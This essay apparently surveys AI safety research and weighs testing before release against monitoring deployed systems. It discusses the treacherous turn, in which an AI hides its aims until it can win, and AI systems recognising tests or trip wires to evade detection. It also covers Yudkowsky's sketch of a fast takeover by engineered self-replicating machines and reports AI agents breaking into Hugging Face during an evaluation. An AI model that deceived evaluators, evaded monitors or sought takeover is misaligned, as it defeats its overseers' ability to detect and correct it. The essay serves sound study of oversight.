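Goertzel disputes the premise that the AI will have alien aims. He accepts that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but developers don't pick minds at random. They build an AI, teach it and work alongside it, and he expects this history to shape what it wants. His *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if it learns them through experience as its intelligence approaches the human level. This is a reason to think a patient deceiver less likely, but it isn't proof, and the example of the AI with the happy sponsor shows how a goal that sounds kind could still go wrong.

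The understanding that the argument assumes is a matter of degree. An AI might know that people test AI systems, yet be unable to tell whether a particular conversation is a test. It would then have to behave well everywhere or risk misbehaving during a test. Whether current models can tell the difference is a question for experiments.

Waiting may also be a poor strategy for an AI. One that cares only about finishing its current task has nothing to gain from years of good behaviour. If it has longer-term aims, its developers may retrain or replace it before its chance comes, which gives it a reason to act early even if it is unlikely to succeed. Bostrom answers that such an AI might accept replacement if its successor would have similar goals, but it would need some reason to expect that. Goertzel doubts more generally that advanced AI systems would care about preserving themselves or their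 goals, and suspects that Bostrom is projecting human concerns onto them.

The argument's weakest premise is perhaps that the AI can judge its own strength. It can't rehearse a takeover any more than its testers can, so it would have to estimate how people would respond to something that has never happened, perhaps from information that its developers control. It might overestimate its strength, strike too soon and fail, which would reveal its intentions. Or it might underestimate its strength and go on cooperating long after it could have won. But developers can't count on the first mistake being harmless, because even a failed attempt could do great damage.

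An AI could also give itself away before it attempted anything. Goertzel argues that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies become complicated to maintain. His alternative to the treacherous turn is known as the "sordid stumble". The Alignment Forum entry replies that many tasks reward an AI for becoming more capable, while few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. Whether a treacherous turn or a sordid stumble is more likely depends on how common deception is and on whether good values are as easy to train as general ability.

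Bostrom allows for a period, which he calls the conception of deception, when an AI has just realised that it needs to deceive people but has not yet hidden this realisation. He thinks this period might be short. Catching an AI during it would require continuous monitoring, including during training, because a test on a fixed date would probably miss it.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation acted before they were too strong to stop, which fits a careless system better than a patient one. We can infer little from this about how many patient systems exist, because those would by definition not yet have done anything to attract attention.

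Even a small chance of a slip changes the result. In the earlier example, suppose each test had a one in ten chance of exposing the patient system, again independently. Twenty passes would then raise the probability of safety to about 0.98, well above the previous ceiling. But the chances might not be independent. If the AI has learned to recognise a certain kind of test, repeating that test twenty times may be little better than running it once.

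Monitoring has a clear advantage when slips are rarer. Suppose an unsafe model shows a sign that it is unsafe in one conversation out of every 100,000, and that somebody would recognise the sign. A test of 5,000 conversations would have about a 5% chance of catching it. In a million conversations with real users, the chance of missing every slip would be about 1 in 22,000. If deceptive AI systems are fallible, the treacherous turn is therefore a reason to collect far more observations than testing before release can provide, as long as people can still recover from the first slip.

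## Irreversible harm: when detection would come too late

Even if an AI concealed nothing and monitors recognised every sign of trouble, the AI could still do lasting damage by acting faster than people could respond. This second argument against relying on detection covers fewer cases than the argument from concealment, because it applies only to harms that nobody can undo.

### When monitoring can prevent a harm

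Monitoring can prevent a harm only if:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful activity until a person or an automatic system recognises it as a problem, and response time runs from then until the activity stops. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because the response also has to work.

Suppose criminals use a chatbot to run a scam that would last six weeks and cheat 100 people a week out of money that no bank can recover. The developer takes ten days to notice the pattern and four more to shut the accounts. That is too late for the 200 people who have already lost their money, but another 400 keep theirs, and the developer can use what it learned to catch the next scam sooner.

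With many harms, each loss may be permanent, but the losses come one after another, so early ones help people prevent later ones. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that humanity learned to manage car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because they happened many times and it survived them. It couldn't learn from an existential disaster in the same way, so he called the reactive approach of seeing what happens and limiting the damage "unworkable" for such risks.

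Bostrom's reason was that such a disaster is permanent, whether it happens quickly or slowly. His categories include "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things people value. He also called for foresight and a willingness to act before disaster strikes. His argument rules out waiting for the disaster to happen, but it is compatible with monitoring, which could support both foresight and early action if it revealed early signs of danger.

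### A takeover within hours

The idea that AI might leave very little time to respond goes back at least to 1965. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who that year imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

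Writers on AI risk call the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it a takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones of months or years and fast ones of minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, gives the equation behind his reasoning:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

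Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Most of the effort comes from people at first, and from the system itself after a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and faster still if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one.

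The equation alone can't establish how long a takeoff would last, because exponential growth might mean doubling every day or every decade. The guide expresses doubt about the argument and describes its most controversial step as the claim that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive or soon reach the crossover. In the guide's example, if Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on web searches, making search 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvements come only about 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did most of its developer's research would produce much stronger feedback, but its strength would have to be measured.

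A project that went through takeoff well ahead of everyone else might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. The project's AI might gain that power itself if its developers could not control it.

Yudkowsky used these ideas to argue for extreme pessimism in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's or greater. Yudkowsky argues that AI may improve too quickly for people to react. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also argues that a sufficiently capable AI with some means of affecting the world could soon stop needing human infrastructure and overpower everyone.

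People must therefore get alignment right on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time an AI operates at a dangerous level of intelligence. A misaligned system at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. An AI could reach this level without anyone giving it control of weapons. Yudkowsky would count an AI as dangerous if it could break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers, or if it could manipulate people as if they were machinery and had any way to communicate with them.

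Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand. He even expects they would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. But they can't use a catastrophic failure of the dangerous system to improve the next one.

If six hours pass between an AI's first unauthorised action and the point at which nobody can regain control, an engineer who reads the logs the next morning is too late. So is a company that learns of an incident after a week, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in. But an automatic monitor might recognise the action in two minutes and cut off the AI's access in one more. The possibility of a fast takeover is therefore a reason to automate monitoring and let monitors halt a system, provided the AI can't disable them first.

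Yudkowsky's best-known example would also take longer than it first appears. In it, an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds tiny self-replicating machines. These spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. The killing might take a second, but making and shipping the proteins and spreading the machines around the world would presumably take days at least.

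People could in principle interrupt this plan at several points. Yudkowsky thinks they would fail to do so because they couldn't work out the consequences of the AI's outputs, and because the AI could choose outputs that misled them. His example thus depends more on people failing to recognise the danger than on the speed of the final attack. If an automatic monitor could recognise a suspicious DNA order, there would be less reason to think detection would come too late.

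### What a gradual takeoff would allow

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought an AI catastrophe would probably not be a sudden takeover by a single AI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world where people already use AI widely before they lose control of it. Some systems fail before then. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police system might start seizing resources and defend itself when people tried to shut it down. People would survive these failures and could learn from them.

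According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

People who label a takeoff differently may still agree about how long it would last. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord describe a takeoff over months, weeks or days as fast and one over years or decades as slow, so one lasting several months would be fast for them and moderate for Bostrom. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. Whether people have three days or three years matters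 much more for monitoring than whether they call the takeoff slow.

In a 2022 essay replying to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but said Yudkowsky often treated this as though people could learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He expected that before any AI could develop molecular machines, another would have done something slightly less impressive, because training selects against systems that hide their abilities. He also expected developers to keep training their systems as capability rose, so a safety method wouldn't have to survive one enormous leap. He thought AI might help with alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous.

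A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, concludes that a slow takeoff gives people time to find and correct problems with their safety methods. For the timing condition, this means a longer period before a harm becomes irreversible. A slow takeoff also provides smaller failures to practise on, which could make later detection and response quicker.

However, gradual takeoff makes monitoring more useful only if real use produces failures that laboratory work would miss. Christiano named toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody could yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions as things researchers could already learn from. Researchers can work on all of these in a laboratory.

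### Failures that people see and cannot stop

Even a takeoff over years might not leave enough time. Much of *What failure looks like* describes how people could gradually lose influence to AI that pursues whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for example, want less crime but can more easily measure complaints and whether people feel safe. AI that is very good at improving these figures may eventually suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complex for people to correct without help from other automated systems, which also pursue measurable goals.

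Christiano doubted that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong. People might be getting richer, and experts might legitimately disagree about whether AI was serving human purposes any worse than corporations or corrupt officials do.

Suppose people have ten years before they can no longer reverse this process. If they take seven years to agree that there is a problem and four to correct it, they are a year too late, even though nothing happened suddenly. Better monitoring would help if it led people to agree sooner. But monitoring relies on measurements too, and the AI might have learned to improve the same complaint figures or satisfaction scores that an investigator would check.

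Even if people recognised the problem, they might not stop it. Christiano expected that countries which put on the brakes would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if one company discovered its AI was planning to kill people and refused to run it, a competitor might build an equally dangerous system two years later. The response therefore has to cover everyone who could cause the harm, which may take far longer than shutting down one model.

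In a comment below Christiano's 2019 essay, Carl Shulman argued that this intermediate stage would be unstable. If people had reasonably well-aligned AI, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, the situation would progress to a near-total loss of control. Christiano thought some failures could remain uncorrected for longer, but agreed that matters would probably get worse quickly. He suggested that a robot takeover might follow after about a year, depending on how early alignment had failed.

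EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to quantify how well efforts to correct AI misbehaviour keep up with it. It modelled the AI labour that goes into building future AI. In the model, cooperative labour makes later systems easier to oversee, and the rest makes them harder to oversee. Cooperative systems sometimes produce uncooperative successors by accident, and monitoring and repairs correct part of the problem.

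With the researchers' central settings, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative. In the median failing case, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI begins contributing as much as people do to AI development. In the fastest case, this takes about five months. A developer could improve its monitors in five months, but few governments could pass and enforce a contested law that quickly.

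In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, so there is often some warning. But every safe course has a dangerous counterpart that looks almost the same. The researchers estimate that detection and repair would have to be three to six times as effective as they assumed to keep the uncooperative share just under 10%, their threshold for high risk. These figures are rough because the calibration treats all misbehaviour as if it spread itself to later systems, which the researchers acknowledge is not true today. The model is better evidence that gradual failure could happen quickly than of how quickly it would happen.

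Small failures may also differ from the large one that people need to prevent. Researchers can give a weak system a simulated chance to seize power and train it to refuse, but Yudkowsky doubts that this training would still work in a much more intelligent system. He also expects a sharp gain in capability to break several safety assumptions at about the same time, so researchers couldn't find and fix the problems one by one.

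Christiano replied that researchers can study at least one of these problems, an AI that changes its behaviour to deceive its developers, before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they can observe the problems that deception would have hidden. This is a good answer for deception, but it doesn't cover failures that arise only when many systems interact.

Christiano described such a failure in 2019. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction. This disrupts the conditions other systems depend on, and they fail too, until people can't recover. He warned that if people are good at fixing small failures, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Engineers could use records of a thousand separate malfunctions to repair each system and still learn little about how the systems would fail together.

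### Whether the argument shaped research

Yudkowsky's list does not compare testing before release with monitoring afterwards. In the nearest passages, he is pessimistic about inspecting an AI's internal workings, its outputs and its behaviour. He is no more hopeful about testing, since he doubts that good behaviour under safe conditions will carry over to dangerous ones. The first critical try could also come before release. Christiano noted that if takeoff were fast enough, the failures he described would happen inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Monitoring would then have to begin during training and internal deployment, and a test just before release could be too late.

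The argument that researchers should favour testing assumes that a test can safely reveal a danger that monitoring would reveal too late. This is plausible for some abilities, such as helping someone design a weapon, because a model can demonstrate the ability without anyone building the weapon. It is much less plausible for a model's willingness to seize power, which might not show until the model had a real opportunity.

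There is little direct evidence that the timing argument determined what researchers worked on. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records Yudkowsky's answer to a question about what MIRI was working on and why. He said civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with the problem on its own, so MIRI would find people who could map out the theoretical problems, raise money for them and hold research workshops. Someone who expected only one chance might well choose theory, but the reason he gave there was that nobody else was doing the work.

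By 2022 Yudkowsky was complaining that the field had largely ignored the difficulties he described. He thought most safety researchers chose problems that let them appear to succeed and publish a paper. Christiano agreed that people gravitated to tractable projects. He said the prevailing plan was to learn about alignment problems if they turned out to be real, and to improve methods step by step. If they were right, most researchers were relying on trial and error, which the need to succeed on the first critical try is supposed to rule out.

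A plan that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 fits the timing argument more closely. Developers repeatedly look for signs of misalignment and correct the problems they find until the system appears well aligned. They wait until then to begin rolling it out in earnest, inside the company and to customers, with monitoring as a "secondary" safeguard. But if serious warning signs appear after that, they return to an earlier step, so the plan still depends on people being able to survive and correct failures.

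The timing argument also poorly explains which research was neglected. It could explain why someone who feared a takeover within hours saw little point in studying logs from ordinary use. But it gives no reason to neglect harms that build up over months and that people could still reverse, such as growing loneliness among users of companion apps. Yet the evidence of an imbalance in the paper counts is strongest for research on AI's effects on people.

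## Monitoring in the safety research agendas of 2016 to 2021

Monitoring became more prominent between 2016 and 2021 in research agendas, in which safety researchers set out the problems they want their field to work on. It came up in scattered places in a widely cited agenda of 2016, was part of one of three categories in 2018, and was one of four main problems by 2021. So a failure to think of monitoring mostly doesn't explain the shortage of research on it. But researchers could work on nearly everything the 2021 agenda listed under monitoring without ever observing a system in use.

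### 2016: a list of causes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect), or close its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking). Its owners might be too busy to check its work as often as its training requires (scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office (distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training).

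The way Amodei and colleagues organised their list helps explain why none of the five problems is called monitoring. They sorted problems by where things went wrong: the designers chose the wrong objective, found the right one impractical to check often enough, or trained the system badly. Monitoring is a way to notice accidents whatever their cause, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the problems with real cases, describes the scheme as based on the technical design process.

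Still, Amodei and colleagues did discuss monitoring. They suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that developers deliberately leave in a system and watch so they can stop an agent as soon as it exploits one. OpenAI's bait tests of Astra used much the same idea before release, but a trip wire could also stay in place during use. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognize the trip wire and do harm elsewhere. They also considered having a person check risky actions, but thought an agent might take too many of them, or act too fast, for anyone to judge.

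In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), the discussion of distributional shift came closest to monitoring a live system. The goal was for a model to perform well in new conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. One method, unsupervised risk estimation, tries to estimate a model's error rate from new cases whose answers aren't yet known. It could be useful even if the model's answers were worthless, because it would only have to show that the error rate was high.

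The experiments proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) needed no live system. To study distributional shift, researchers could train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and check whether its confidence matched its accuracy on recordings of noisy or accented speech. For side effects, they could build a toy world with a block to move and vases to avoid. For scalable oversight, they could show a learning program its reward on a random 10% of attempts and see whether it still learned quickly.

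Amodei and colleagues had good reason for this, because they wanted problems ready for experiments. They thought the relatively simple systems of 2016 might not have these failures, or that developers could correct them without much harm. If an advertising system developed an obviously faulty feedback loop, its owner could replace the system and lose only some revenue. They worried more about future systems that would act more independently, which nobody could monitor yet.

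### 2018: monitoring as part of assurance

DeepMind researchers soon built toy worlds of this kind for eight safety problems, including side effects and distributional shift (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*). Each environment scores safe behaviour with a performance function that the agent can't see. The researchers used this function to sort the problems into two categories, specification and robustness. A developer has no such score for a system in real use, because nobody has written down the right behaviour for every situation it might meet.

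The following year Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the gridworlds, and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, in the essay that opened DeepMind's safety research blog. Vika (2018) announced the blog that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the three categories. Its organisers described specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as "monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity before and during its operation".

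The workshop organisers divided assurance into four research areas, including monitoring. Their questions about monitoring were close to the ordinary sense of the word: how people could tell whether large-scale systems were performing well, and what tools would help them find and fix faults. They treated interpretability separately, as a way to judge whether a system works as intended before large-scale deployment. Monitoring was only one of 11 areas across the three categories, and they gave it two short questions, whereas for reward hacking they could point researchers to a collection of more than 40 examples.

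Monitoring then disappeared from the categories as others borrowed them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described assurance as making sure that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. The other briefs in its series covered robustness, interpretability, specification and uncertainty. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which mapped the field for CSET, covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability had in effect replaced assurance, and researchers can do much of this work on a model that nobody is using.

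### 2021: one of four main problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave monitoring much more prominence, listing it as one of four problems. The others were robustness, alignment and "systemic safety", which meant using machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks. Two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 agenda.

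They clearly had systems in use in mind. They compared operating a powerful AI system to operating a nuclear power plant or an aircraft carrier, where staff need early warning of hazards. Monitoring would help people detect malicious use, decide when to overrule a system, and discover abilities its developers didn't know it had. But the five tasks they listed under monitoring can all be studied without users:

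| Task | What researchers want to find | How they can study it without users |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Unusual inputs or behaviour, including new kinds of misuse | Mix familiar and unfamiliar images, and score a detector on telling them apart |
| Calibration | Whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time | Compare its confidence with known answers |
| Honesty | Whether a model asserts only what it believes | Ask related questions and look for contradictions |
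| Backdoors | Hidden triggers that an attacker planted during training | Plant a trigger and see whether another team finds it |
| Hazardous capabilities | Dangerous abilities that nobody intended | Put the model through a changing set of test tasks |

These experiments are evaluations because they need no users, even when they are meant to help build a better monitor. The last one is a dangerous-capability evaluation. A researcher could spend years on this agenda without opening a usage log, and fixed datasets were easier to get and made results easier to compare. This helps explain why hardly any of the safety papers Silva counted used evidence from deployed systems, even though monitoring was a leading problem in 2021.

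Work on fixed datasets can still produce useful tools. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for detectors that would work on real tasks, such as finding malware or network intruders. They also said the harder problem in calibration was keeping a model's confidence accurate on data unlike its training data. But a detector's score on a dataset can be a poor guide to its usefulness in practice.

*Summary of ML Safety Course*, a set of notes on teaching AI safety, explains anomaly detection in terms of two scores: the share of real anomalies a detector catches, and the share of normal cases it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal cases. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it raises 960 alarms, of which 950 are genuine. If a company then runs it on a million conversations, of which 100 are anomalous, it raises 95 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false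 ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine.

Both scores are the same as before, but anomalies are much rarer. The company can only learn how rare they are from real use. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that too many false alarms would lead operators to stop paying attention.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave an example of something users found after a model's release. An image-making system produced much better pictures when users added the words "generated by Unreal Engine", the name of a program for making video games. To find such surprises, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested better tools for inspecting models rather than studying what users try, and they asked large research groups to scan their models for many possible capabilities.

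Their agenda discussed effects on people under alignment, not monitoring. They observed that some platforms had addicted many users by maximising clicks. To address unintended effects of this kind, they proposed more cautious agents and more complex environments in which feedback loops could appear. They did not propose following the platforms' users, so the agenda left out the kind of monitoring for which the shortage of papers is clearest. More recently, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gave monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem its own heading, next to monitoring of AI systems.

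### What experts said companies should do

By 2023, experts on advanced AI almost unanimously supported monitoring. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 of them to take a survey and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May that year. About half the respondents (25) worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with 13 each from academia and civil society. They rated 50 statements about what such companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were their answers on the main kinds of testing and monitoring:

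| Practice | Strongly agreed | Agreed strongly or somewhat | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 92.2% | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 86.3% | 98.0% | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 84.3% | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| External red-teaming before deployment | 82.4% | 98.0% | 1.76 |
| Close monitoring of deployed systems | 78.4% | 98.0% | 1.75 |
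| Further dangerous-capability evaluations after deployment | 78.4% | 97.3% | 1.73 |
| Reporting of accidents and near misses | 76.5% | 96.1% | 1.72 |

All 51 respondents answered each question except the one on evaluations after deployment, which 37 answered. Support for testing was slightly stronger, with 47 people strongly agreeing with risk assessment before deployment and 40 with monitoring. But monitoring ranked sixth out of 50, and the gap between it and red-teaming equals one person moving one step along the scale. The abstract names the five highest-rated practices as examples of 98% agreement. Monitoring had the same level of agreement but ranked just below those five, so someone who read only the abstract might think experts cared less about it.

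The monitoring statement was also broad. It covered how people use deployed systems and "what impact they have on society", so respondents were endorsing studying effects on people as well as detecting faults and misuse.

Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Toby Ord, who have all written about how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, are among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Their individual answers are anonymous, but only one of the 51 respondents disagreed with monitoring, so at least two of these three must have supported it. Evidently, they could take the risk of an AI takeover seriously without thinking monitoring was pointless.

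These statements were easy to agree with, though. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each one, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised the figures. They did not ask anyone to rank the practices or divide a budget, so a respondent who strongly supported both testing and monitoring might still have wanted to spend nine-tenths of the money on testing. The survey was also about what companies should do, which may differ from what respondents thought researchers should study, and it can't establish what the field believed in 2016.

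Respondents gave weaker support to treating internal deployments like external ones, with a mean rating of 0.97 from the 36 who answered. That statement called for a risk assessment beforehand but didn't mention monitoring while staff used the model. When Schuett and colleagues asked which practices were missing from their list, one suggestion was that companies save logs of interactions with their systems.

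Schuett and colleagues also looked for public evidence of what companies were already doing. They found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitored their deployed systems, and strongly suspected that Anthropic did too. They found no public statements on how far companies repeated dangerous-capability evaluations after deployment or reported safety incidents. Evidence of testing was easier to find. All three companies used red-teaming, and OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before its release.

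The gap was therefore much wider in the work researchers did than in the views they endorsed. Part of it arose when they turned a general aim, such as warning a system's operators, into experiments that needed no operators or users. Researchers could also support monitoring without knowing how to do it. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey, participants raised open questions, including how to monitor the use of AI systems while respecting users' privacy.

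## How benchmarks favoured testing before release

Researchers may have endorsed monitoring but studied other subjects partly because those were easier to score. Machine-learning researchers have competed on shared benchmarks since the late 1980s, and much AI safety research appears at their conferences. A developer can run a benchmark on a model that nobody uses yet, but most of what monitors look for has no agreed score. This explanation fits which work was neglected better than the fear of a sudden takeover does. However, some subjects grew without benchmarks, and researchers could probably have built benchmarks for monitors sooner.

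### The common task method

The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), credits much of machine learning's success to a way of organising research that the linguist Mark Liberman called the common task framework. An organiser publishes a set of examples with the right answers, such as speech recordings with transcripts. Competing teams use them to build programs that can answer new examples. The organiser keeps a second set hidden, runs every team's program on it, and scores the results by a single rule, such as the share of words transcribed correctly. A public ranking shows which method is ahead.

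The method appealed to funders who had lost patience with AI. In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, accused machine-translation researchers of falling for "glamor and deceit", and American funding for their work nearly disappeared. DARPA, the US military's research agency, kept giving a few AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered this as "patient money". At the time, they judged demonstrations by eye and considered one good if it did something no machine had done before.

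*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA changed the way it funded speech recognition. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for the field, wanted to know what the agency was getting for its money. He proposed a contest in which the most accurate program would win the grant and every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the firm BBN narrowly beat the only other entry, a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University. The BBN program won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but the scores were hard to dispute.

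NIST, which reviewed the state of AI monitoring decades later, prepared the hidden data and refereed when DARPA extended the method to machine translation. Similar contests followed in information retrieval and fingerprint recognition. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) report in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Defense Department wanted researchers to work on the technology.

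Academics adopted the practice without needing a government sponsor. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha set up an online collection of datasets that anyone could download, and ranking programs by their scores on such data became central to the field. The best-known contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and ran every year from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won it with an error rate more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Other researchers soon switched to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In 2018 language researchers got a similar contest called GLUE, a set of English-language tasks with a public leaderboard.

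Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but by then machine-learning researchers had put many of them on the internet for everyone to use, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts. This weakened the protection against contamination but made benchmarks even easier to use.

### Why benchmarks suited academic careers

Shared benchmarks made research faster. Raji and colleagues cite a language researcher who recalled that teams used to update their experimental results twice a year and could now do so every hour. Major breakthroughs remained rare, but a team could publish a small improvement because everyone agreed on how to measure it. Donoho, following Liberman, writes that a gain of 1% could be a reason to celebrate.

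Koch and Peterson found that a top benchmark score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main machine-learning conferences. They argue that the "safest career choice" was therefore to start with the best existing method and improve it slightly.

A doctoral student can download 1,000 test questions, run ten language models on them over a weekend, and report a ranking that any reviewer can check. Another student who wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot makes pupils less willing to attempt problems alone needs a school's permission, a comparison group and at least a term of records, and the company may change the model halfway through. The second study could be far more informative, but it is slower and riskier, and nobody can rerun it. If both students need three papers to graduate, the first has an advantage.

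The common task method also encouraged researchers to think of a test as the end of the job. Donoho writes that a winning program has necessarily passed a test and so is "essentially ready for immediate deployment". He mentions an exception in a footnote. Netflix, then a DVD-rental and streaming company, paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its customers' film choices, but never put the winning program into service.

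Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning a field that produces a great deal by concentrating on one approach at the expense of others. They estimated publication rates for different machine-learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on its rivals stayed flat even though the field was growing quickly. They don't blame benchmarks alone, because deep learning also benefited from graphics chips, very large datasets and investment by technology companies.

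Their evidence is about which methods researchers used, though. Showing that benchmarks also influenced which safety problems researchers chose would take an additional argument.

### Why monitoring is hard to score

That argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers tend to work on problems where they can score their progress.
2. They can easily score a model before release by giving it a fixed set of tasks.
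3. They can't easily score progress in monitoring, because the inputs keep changing, few live cases come with a known right answer, and companies keep most of the data private.
4. Monitoring therefore attracts less research than testing before release.

Changing inputs make ranking difficult because everyone must be tested on the same task. Conversations collected in January may no longer resemble what users write in June. If the organiser replaces the test set, nobody can tell whether a higher score in June comes from a better monitor or easier conversations. But researchers who keep working with the old set may just get better at detecting January's problems.

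The lack of reliably labelled data is probably a more serious problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the key challenge in measuring how well monitors detect misbehaviour. When a coding agent takes a shortcut, for example, even an expert may struggle to tell whether it deliberately exploited a loophole or was merely incompetent.

This difficulty varies with the kind of monitoring. Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company that Donoho discusses, predicts whether people will repay card transactions. It must justify its accuracy to banks and regulators, and it can because it eventually learns who paid. A developer that wrongly clears a deceptive model may never find out, and no later event will show whether a chatbot has made somebody lonelier.

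### A good score and 10,000 false alarms

Serious harm is rare in real use, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. For the same reason, a benchmark with reliable labels can still rank monitors in the wrong order.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a balanced benchmark, where half the transcripts are harmful, its accuracy is the average of 90% and 99%, or 94.5%. On a million real transcripts, of which 10 are harmful, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9 correct ones. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

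A more cautious monitor might catch only 70% of harmful transcripts but wrongly flag just 0.01% of harmless ones. The table compares the two, along with a useless monitor that never flags anything:

| Monitor | Accuracy on balanced benchmark | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Accuracy on the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 94.5% | 9 | about 10,000 | 99.0% |
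| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 85.0% | 7 | about 100 | 99.99% |
| Never flags anything | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 99.999% |

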